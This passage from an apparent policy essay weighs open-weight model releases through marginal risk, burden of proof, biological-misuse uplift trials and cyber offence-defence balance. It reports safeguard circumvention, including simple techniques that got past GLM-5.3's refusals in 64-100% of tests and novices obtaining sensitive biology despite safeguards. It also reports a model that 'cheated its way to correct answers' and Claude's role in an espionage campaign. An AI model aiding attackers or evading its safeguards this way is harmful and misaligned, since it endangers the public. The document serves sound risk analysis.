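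That comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, since the researchers did not give its rivals the same hostile training. But their training data were limited and their software tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. They also measured risk only by test scores, although a model that is easier to run or fine-tune could attract more misuse at the same score. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product. The work is still more informative than most evaluations, because the majority, according to Tse and colleagues, make no systematic comparison with existing tools and models.

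A comparison made at release can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1. Its stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its refusals, and users could fine-tune it further. They want developers to define in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. Even for an open model, a new evaluation can warn defenders and inform later releases.

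### Small additions that accumulate

If every developer reasons as OpenAI did, each release can pass the test while the total risk keeps rising. Bengio and colleagues make this objection in the 2026 report, and Wallace and colleagues warn of the same problem with a series of open releases.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk today is 100 units and that each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk present at the time. The first release raises the risk to 105 units, the second to 110.25 and the tenth to about 163 (100 × 1.05^10). No developer has added more than 5%, but the total has risen by 63%. After fifteen releases it would have more than doubled. The tenth release also adds nearly eight units where the first added five, though both developers can truthfully report an increase of 5%.

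The objection assumes that each model offers attackers something new. If ten developers publish models with similar abilities, the first may add 5% to the risk and the others almost nothing. Defences can also improve. Even if each release added 5%, the total would be slightly lower after ten releases than at the start if defences removed 5% of the risk after each one. So accumulation is a danger when open models keep getting more capable, as they have, and defences do not keep up.

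An open release can also increase risk indirectly if closed providers' policies let them lower their safeguards toward those of the least careful developer. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found in October 2025 that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account when assessing risk. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it would have to remain more protective than the other developer.

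Williams and colleagues also explain why releasing a model can add risk even when an equally capable one is already available. The existing model cancels out the added risk only if attackers know about it, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. The researchers doubt that all three conditions usually hold. An obscure model that needs a room full of hardware is a poor substitute for a famous one that runs on a single machine, even if both get the same test scores.

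Some critics reject the whole approach. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on an internet forum, calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The post gives the example of a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of equally careless laboratories would hardly excuse it. This comparison fits accidents better than misuse. Each unsafe laboratory is a separate source of leaks, so one more adds almost a percentage point to the monthly risk, and a proper calculation of marginal risk would count that increase. But a terrorist who already has one suitable model may gain little from a second.

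Calculating marginal risk doesn't settle who is responsible for the harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, but courts in some countries would still hold all five owners liable. By the same reasoning, ten developers could share the blame for a danger that none of them had noticeably increased.

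### A fixed baseline or a ceiling

One way to stop the baseline from rising is to hold it constant. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers don't consistently state which they use, so two companies can both report a small marginal risk and mean very different things. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that developers must not justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one.

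With a fixed baseline, the tenth developer in the example would have to report a 63% increase, which is much harder to ignore. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pointed out in June 2025 that a fixed standard holds back careful developers while others go ahead, and doesn't account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. Anthropic used 2023 as its baseline when it first assessed a model, but it too allowed itself to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

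Another problem with a fixed baseline is that, for open weights, it shows how far total risk has risen better than it shows what one developer can do about it. Suppose a dangerous model is already public and a second developer has one just like it. Measured against 2023, the second model looks very dangerous, but withholding it would prevent almost no harm because attackers can use the first.

A ceiling on total risk has a similar weakness. If the ceiling in the example were 120 units, the first three releases would raise the risk to about 116 and the fourth would push it over 120. The fourth developer would have to withhold a model that adds little more risk than each of the earlier ones did. If someone published it anyway, authorities could not recall the weights and would need better defences to bring the risk back under the ceiling.

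It would also be necessary to measure the total risk, which nobody can yet do precisely. Companies mostly use levels of model ability instead, such as OpenAI's "High". Few say clearly how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its limits in terms that outsiders could verify.

Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute as well as marginal risk. This seems right, because marginal risk indicates only whether withholding a particular model would help. Absolute risk indicates whether some action is needed, which might be screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing software rather than stopping a release.

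### Who has to prove what

Because the measurements are so uncertain, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) places it on those who want restrictions. The essay argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if evidence shows, with a minimum level of confidence, that it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. It also argues that society would not accept limits on electricity or the web without specific evidence of harm, and that keeping open models behind the frontier would leave everyone renting essential technology from a few firms.

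The case for putting the burden on developers starts from the fact that the tests are weak. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It had made the model available anyway, but as a closed model that it could monitor and withdraw.

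If Krueger is right, a government that strictly required proof of safety would forbid every release, including harmless ones, while one that strictly required proof of danger would allow any model whose dangers testers had failed to find. It could not correct that second mistake once the weights were public.

Gopal and colleagues suggest a way to avoid demanding proof from either side. A developer that publishes its model's weights, or lets them be stolen, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set size that the model helped to cause, whoever carried it out. Developers would have to carry insurance, as owners of nuclear power plants do, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing extra to insure. Insurers would then have a reason to pay for good tests. But they would have to price an event that has never happened, and the damage could exceed what any insurer can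 pay. The AI Frontiers essay objects to such uncertain liability because it falls hardest on open developers.

The burden of proof could reasonably depend on what is already public. If a model only matches others that anyone can download, restricting it would achieve little, so those who want to restrict it should have to explain the benefit. If a model would go well beyond every open model in a dangerous field, the developer should have to present the evidence, because it knows the most about the model and cannot undo a mistaken release. Regulators would also have to compare each model with those available in a fixed earlier year, because otherwise they would miss a large increase made up of many small ones.

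Tse and colleagues also scale the scrutiny to the model, but they reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open releases that surpass the best closed models. This seems too lenient, because an open model can trail the best closed models and still give attackers far more capability than they could previously use without supervision. Kimi K3, for example, would not have faced the strictest tier, because Moonshot said it trailed the two strongest closed models.

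The opposing sides agree more about testing than about restriction. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision that considers known risks. Amodei would go further and make testing mandatory. The hard case is a model whose test results are unclear. The essay's rule would let the developer publish it, while a precautionary rule would hold it back until better tests existed. Krueger does not expect any amount of investment to produce such tests in the foreseeable future.

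## Whether information is what stops biological misuse

The argument for restriction starts from the premise that some models substantially help people who intend grave harm. Critics dispute this most often about biological weapons. They argue that the instructions are already public and following them is the hard part, so a model that supplies information removes no real obstacle.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, took this position at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026. In the transcript published as *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he calls the danger that people will use AI for hacking or to get a bioweapon recipe "very widely overstated". Press coverage of the event includes a reason that is not in the transcript, which is that having a recipe is relatively easy but building the weapon is incredibly complicated, particularly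 for someone who doesn't want to die from it.

### What past weapons programmes suggest

The best historical support for this view is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation. The book examines the American and Soviet programmes and the secret efforts of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. She argues that besides money, materials and scientific documents, programmes needed experienced people who worked together for years under managers who let them share what they knew. Much of this knowledge was tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

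Spending alone did not ensure success. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million and Iraq about $80 million, compared with $700 million for the United States and $35 billion for the Soviet Union. Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds, and its biological attacks failed.

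Warnings that biology would soon become easy are also old. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 article, cites one from 2003, when a writer said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". It treats the idea that amateur biology would equip terrorists as a myth.

The strongest version of the claim is that an attack requires a series of physical steps, that the necessary skill is hard to learn from text, and that organisations far richer than any lone attacker failed even though they had the documents. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) adds that researchers had no detailed account of how better access to information would raise the risk along the whole path from plan to release.

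But the history is about documents and people, not language models. Much of the dispute is about whether a language model is more like a document or more like an experienced colleague, who can answer questions when an experiment fails.

### Four kinds of help

"Information" can mean at least four things that a model might supply, and the claim is not equally convincing for all of them.

LeCun's argument is strongest for facts. Anyone can find published findings with a search engine, so a model that repeats them adds little. When developers filter dangerous biology out of training data, they mainly remove such facts.

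Selection and planning mean deciding which published findings to trust, which method suits the materials at hand, and what to do first. Someone can have every relevant paper and still choose badly. A search engine helps much less here because a beginner doesn't know what to search for.

Experienced colleagues used to help with troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment went wrong. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers it an immediate concern that models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire. How far they can do so depends on the kind of knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026), an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguishes judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't, physical skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team.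 A model could plausibly supply much of the judgement, but it can only describe the physical skill.

Jia and colleagues also think critics exaggerate how long the basic skills take to learn. They estimate that simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, and that learning to run a whole procedure takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but they argue that the simplest forms of misuse would not require that skill.

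Finally, a model might do some of the work itself. AI agents can already search databases and run scientific software. Laboratory work still needs people or robots, and LeCun said in the same speech that AI remains "completely insufficient" for dealing with the physical world.

### What people can do on paper

The first controlled studies, in early 2024, supported the sceptics. RAND, an American research organisation, had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Compared with plans made using the internet alone, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other scored slightly higher. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. The participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

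OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version with fewer refusals. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25 compared with the internet alone. Neither gain was statistically significant.

These results come from models that are now very old. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them involving images. They cover knowledge that scientists normally pick up on the job. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

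This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat facts, but it does not show that a beginner could use the answers. An expert wrote each question and included the details that matter, which a beginner in a laboratory might never notice.

In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey went further and rejected the claim that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and argued that words can convey most of what such a project requires. They also put questions to three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

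That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses, nobody in the study followed the models' guidance in a laboratory, and there was no comparison group. The paper does show that as early as 2024, models, including an open one, could supply more than isolated facts.

Since early 2025, Anthropic has compared plans that people write with Claude's help to plans written without it. At first, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail, but the gains from using Claude were large enough to contribute to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a later trial, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled the scores of biologists with doctorates on a virus-related planning task. The 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes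 a trial with 33 participants. Biologists with a model earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The assessors still judged none of the plans fully workable.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough written study of beginners. It had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical training, and each worked under only one of those conditions, usually on a single long task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks, and those using models could compare answers from several.

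Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but their accuracy was still only about 17%, compared with about 5%. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them well.

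Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That weakens the contrast between closed and open models, at least for the closed models of mid-2025.

The best evidence on the fourth kind of help, labour, comes from another RAND report. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models, some closed and some open-weight, on research software that normally requires expertise. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which program performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose one for a realistic project. They could run two of the programs, though not reliably, and often failed because of ordinary data-handling errors.

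Refusals or filters often stopped the leading closed models from doing the riskier tasks. Users of an open model could remove those safeguards, and better agents tend to make fewer errors of the kind that remain. So the claim that models supply only information is already false for work done on a computer, even if their help is still unreliable.

### What happened in the laboratory

Written tests don't measure whether a person who has a good answer can act on it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was an early attempt to check this. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine exercise in engineering bacteria, some with a reasoning model and others with only the internet. The model seemed to help somewhat, but ten people are too few to tell whether it did.

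Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, with their safety filters switched off.

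The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on harmless tasks that stand in for stages of building a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out what materials they needed. The people judging the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome. The median forecast was much higher, at 27% with models and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with models and 30% without.

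The smaller measures were more favourable to the models. People who had them succeeded more often at keeping cells alive in culture (69% against 55%), though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Across all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

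The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants' views also give the sceptics some support. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

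Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, their November 2026 paper, challenged the explanation that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history would suggest, which is that the participants lacked manual skill. They looked at one task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection before assembling them.

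More than half of the 60 people who requested materials failed before their manual skill could matter, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. In the original analysis, manual skill had looked like the problem because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task. However, many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

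If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

The cell-culture result supports the same conclusion. Scientists usually learn that skill from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult, yet more than half the people without any AI managed it. Together, the two findings suggest that selection was a bigger obstacle than the bottleneck claim implies, and hand skills a smaller one. Models have since improved at selection, but nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so it remains unknown how many more people would finish.

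### What each kind of test misses

A laboratory trial measures whether people notice a problem, ask about it, recognise a wrong answer and act on a correct one. It can also underestimate the danger. Active Site's participants could not study at home or ask other people for help, and 40% of those with access to a model never uploaded a picture, although photographs might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. The trial lasted eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer. But the organisers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, which made success easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing.

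Written tests are quicker, can cover sensitive subjects without anyone handling a pathogen, and can include specialists who would be hard to recruit for two months. Developers can also use them on every new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. Righetti, who helped run the trial, suggested in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that researchers hold such trials about twice a year to check the written tests developers use in between.

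He adds that this schedule suits only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, because a few months of extra risk may then be tolerable. A developer of open weights would need the laboratory evidence before releasing them.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial that tested whether a novice could write a better plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with Beam than with Kimi K3. K3 is already public, so the comparison directly addresses marginal risk. But the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Reflection has only started laboratory trials, which are intended for more capable models.

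Most of the research also concerns beginners, who have the most to learn. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI models, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. A trained biologist who lacks one speciality might need help only with selection and troubleshooting, which models now do well in written tests. No published trial has tested such people in a laboratory.

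*The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a sceptical essay of April 2026, quotes a related warning from Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson. They think AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. The Active Site result provides little reassurance about a group that already has skilled people and a laboratory.

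### Why one improved step may not matter

The bottleneck claim depends partly on how probabilities multiply. Suppose an attacker must find the facts, make a sound plan, obtain the materials without being caught and complete the laboratory work. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is the product of their separate chances. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

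| What changes | Facts | Plan | Materials | Laboratory | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 25% | 50% | 1% | 1 |
| Facts become certain | 100% | 25% | 50% | 1% | 1.25 |
| Planning improves | 80% | 75% | 50% | 1% | 3 |
| Laboratory success improves | 80% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| All three improve | 100% | 75% | 50% | 20% | 75 |
| All three improve, but materials become harder to get | 100% | 75% | 5% | 20% | 7.5 |

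Guaranteeing that the facts are found adds almost nothing, because they were already easy to find. Better planning triples the number of successes per 1,000 attempts, but only from 1 to 3, because most attempts still fail in the laboratory. If laboratory success were already 20%, the same improvement in planning would add 40 successes per 1,000. The gains from improving each of the three steps alone sum to about 21 successes per 1,000, while improving all three together adds 74.

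So LeCun could be right about facts, and about the models of 2024, and still be wrong about a model that helps with several steps at once. The example also leaves out that an attacker can repeat a failed experiment, that some people are good at every step, and that a model might increase the number of attempts by making the project look feasible.

*Who Should We Fear More*, a study that models an attack as a chain of steps, finds that the hardest step is the main limit on an attacker. Any attack would probably come from someone with considerable resources, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. A tool that removes steps would therefore change both how much danger there is and who poses it.

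Righetti has estimated the risk from a chain of this kind for individuals and groups of up to five people. He imagines an AI system that enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to build a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them make a credible plan of attack. He estimates that this would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. His ranges are very wide, and the one for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

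The Active Site trial gave no sign that mid-2025 models had passed that threshold. The models helped with cell culture, but people who used them were no more likely to complete all three core tasks than people who didn't. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a 25% success rate with models and 5% without. The forecasters said this result would raise their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidents included, from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, which makes sense if other obstacles remain.

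These estimates are guesses about an event with no precedent, useful mainly for showing what people disagree about. A small yearly probability can still justify precautions if the harm is an epidemic. But it can't justify restricting a particular model unless someone shows that the model helps with enough of the steps.

### Slow defences and controls on materials

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines. US regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating the population took far longer. Giving everyone the same model does not remove this delay,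 because defenders still have to run trials, build factories and reach millions of people.

Amodei presents this as a worry that still needs testing. The argument also depends on the first premise, that models can get an attacker through the laboratory work. If they can't, the slowness of vaccines matters no more than it did before, but if they can, wide access will probably favour the attacker in biology, whatever its effects in other fields.

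Opponents of restriction can reply that society can act before the outbreak. An attacker who plans to build a virus needs physical materials, and governments can control those whether or not the attacker used AI. The main proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make it can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. In the last row of the table, making materials ten times harder to obtain removes nine-tenths of the risk that the improved model had created.

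Screening has a practical advantage over restricting a model, because governments can strengthen screening after the weights are public. It also works against people who never used AI, and it leaves researchers free to use the model for everything else.

DNA screening is still far from complete, though. Righetti reports that many DNA companies try to detect suspicious orders but some do not screen at all, and he rates obtaining the materials as only moderately difficult. The physician Céline Gounder found gaps in American DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). She was writing about five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research, which Anthropic blocked voluntarily. Gounder points out that there were no legal safeguards to back up that decision.

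Screening also depends partly on model safeguards. Righetti wants developers to test, among other things, whether a model can help someone evade screening. A capable model without safeguards could therefore weaken the control that is supposed to make its release acceptable. Screening also doesn't stop an attacker who steals a pathogen instead of building one. And like a national ban on releasing weights, a national screening law doesn't cover suppliers in other countries.

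## Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers in computer security

Breaking into a computer system is work done on a computer, so an AI agent can carry it out as well as describe it. LeCun called the dangers of AI, including hacking, overstated, reportedly because having a recipe is much easier than building the weapon, but that reason doesn't carry over from biology to computing. An agent can read code, run tools and try again after a failure, and each failed attempt uses only a little computing time. The attacker needs no laboratory and no materials that a supplier could refuse to sell. An attack that works on one copy of a program will often work on thousands of others.

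Claude did most of the tactical work in the espionage campaign of 2025, although people had to check its results. Open-weight models have improved since then. Zhipu announced one such model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, and the security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks that each required a series of dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

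But defence is computer work too. An agent can help find a flaw in a program and write the correction, and a software company can then send the correction to millions of machines within days, faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine. So the claim that a model can substantially help attackers is easier to accept in computer security than in biology, but a model can also do much more for defenders. The dispute is about which side gains more when a developer publishes the weights.

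### The offence-defence balance

A technology's offence-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders benefit more once both can use it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies the idea to published research, which can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to prevent misuse. Which effect is larger depends mainly on four factors.

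| Factor | Defenders gain more when | Attackers gain more when |
|---|---|---|
| Whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway | They already have it or would soon discover it | Only publication would give it to them |
| Who can apply it | It takes skill or resources that defenders mostly have | Attackers can use it as it stands |
| Whether a fix exists | Publication leads more people to look for a fix, and they can find one | The weakness is hard or impossible to remove |
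| How fast fixes spread | Fixes reach most users automatically | Every owner has to act or buy new equipment |

The marginal risk of publishing a model depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which differs between attackers. A state agency may have equally good tools of its own, while a criminal gang may have nothing comparable until someone publishes a model. Attackers also need to be able to run the model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, so running it takes data-centre hardware. Defenders have far more of that hardware, but an attacker with money can rent enough.

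Programmers can correct most software flaws once they know about them. But attackers can also use AI to deceive people, and a software update can't stop someone from believing a convincing message.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people debating AI have borrowed conclusions from an older debate about whether researchers should publish the software flaws they find. Publishing flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that nobody can assume the same of publishing AI research. A researcher who discloses a flaw tells the software's maker what to fix, whereas a developer who publishes a model gives both attackers and defenders a tool for finding unknown flaws. Defenders still have to find, verify and fix those flaws before attackers find them.

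### How fast fixes spread

Web browsers update themselves, so most users have a fix soon after the maker publishes it. Hospital scanners, factory controllers and old routers may run for years without one, because their owners may be unable to switch them off to install it or their makers may have gone out of business.

The table below uses invented figures to show why this matters. It assumes that 1,000 organisations use each product, that attackers learn of a flaw when the maker publishes the fix, and that each week a fixed share of the organisations still exposed install the fix. It also assumes that a capable model cuts the time attackers need to prepare a working attack from four weeks to one.

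| Product | Share installing the fix each week | Exposed after four weeks | Exposed after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | 99% | 0 | 10 |
| Company servers | 50% | 63 | 500 |
| Rarely patched equipment | 5% | 815 | 950 |

Faster attackers gain most against the company servers, where the number of exposed organisations rises from 63 to 500. The newly exposed organisations used to be safe because they usually installed fixes before anyone was ready to attack. Chmura (2026) predicted something similar in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. She expected AI to shorten the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used, and attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software to increase within months.

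Speed matters less for rarely patched equipment because slow attackers could already reach most of it. Its owners were protected partly because few people had the skill or the wish to attack them, and a public model could give more people the skill. The same model would not help a hospital much, because the hospital could use it to find weak points in its own network and isolate vulnerable machines, but would usually have to wait for the manufacturer to fix the software. Wide access is therefore most likely to favour defenders where updates are automatic, and attackers where they are not.

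### The argument that defenders need comparable models

In a letter published in July 2026, Nvidia and others argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They added that open models let many separate teams find and fix vulnerabilities.

The word "comparable" matters because fixing most of a program's flaws gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one. Suppose attackers use a new model to find 20 flaws in a large program, a random selection of all the flaws that anyone could find. If defenders have already fixed 90% of all those findable flaws, the chance that at least one of the 20 still works is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If defenders have fixed 99%, the chance falls to 18%.

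If attackers and defenders use similar models, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, so the flaws defenders fix will not be a random selection. A defender who runs the attackers' model first can remove the flaws that attackers would have found with it. This is a strong reason to give defenders good models, and an even stronger reason to give them better models than attackers have.

Amodei replied in Anthropic's July statement that he did not accept that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and that the opposite seemed at least as likely. His example was biology, where defence is slow, and he gave no similar example for computing. He wants tests before release to answer the question. Such tests can show how well a model finds and exploits flaws, but not how quickly thousands of organisations will install fixes, which also affects who benefits.

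The letter establishes that defenders need capable models, but defenders can also use closed ones, and publishing the weights equips attackers who had nothing as good. Its argument is therefore most convincing when attackers already have a comparable model, and much less convincing as a reason to be the first developer to release a model that capable.

Saxe called the release of GLM-5.2 an emergency, but he thinks wide access could favour defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and control the software, so they can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. He thinks they also have more reason to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing. In his view, a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses.

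Checking software before release helps defenders, but it protects new programs better than the large amount of old code already in use. If Saxe is right about skilled teams, a public model adds little to what they can do, and the main danger comes from less skilled attackers who could not break in before. He also observes that AI has been able to help with deceptive messages for a few years without transforming attackers' operations. This is somewhat reassuring, but for most of that time AI agents could not carry out a long attack by themselves.

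Saxe wants wider access to closed models. He also wants American developers to release open weights more aggressively, partly because he thinks it would be very risky for them to abandon the open-weight market.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 did slightly better than Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws, but much worse at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in source code, it scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build working attacks on real software, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

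Both sides benefit from finding flaws. Defenders also build working attacks to show that a flaw is serious, but the ability to build them is more useful to attackers. Zhipu's figures therefore seem fairly favourable to defence, since they show GLM-5.3 matching the best closed models at finding flaws but trailing them at exploiting them. But attackers without access to those closed models would compare GLM-5.3 with other open models, and by that comparison it was a large step. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had measured 32% for Kimi K3.

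Anthropic's assessment, published on 29 September as *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own and that its weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Zhipu's own results show a wider gap, possibly because it compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5.

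Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Experts hardly need these techniques, since they could remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, but the techniques let people who can't fine-tune a model get its help. The researchers accept that the same abilities can benefit defenders.

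Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in these conclusions, but testers without that interest also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs CAISI, called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On tests similar to the 13 that Irregular gave GLM-5.3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten.

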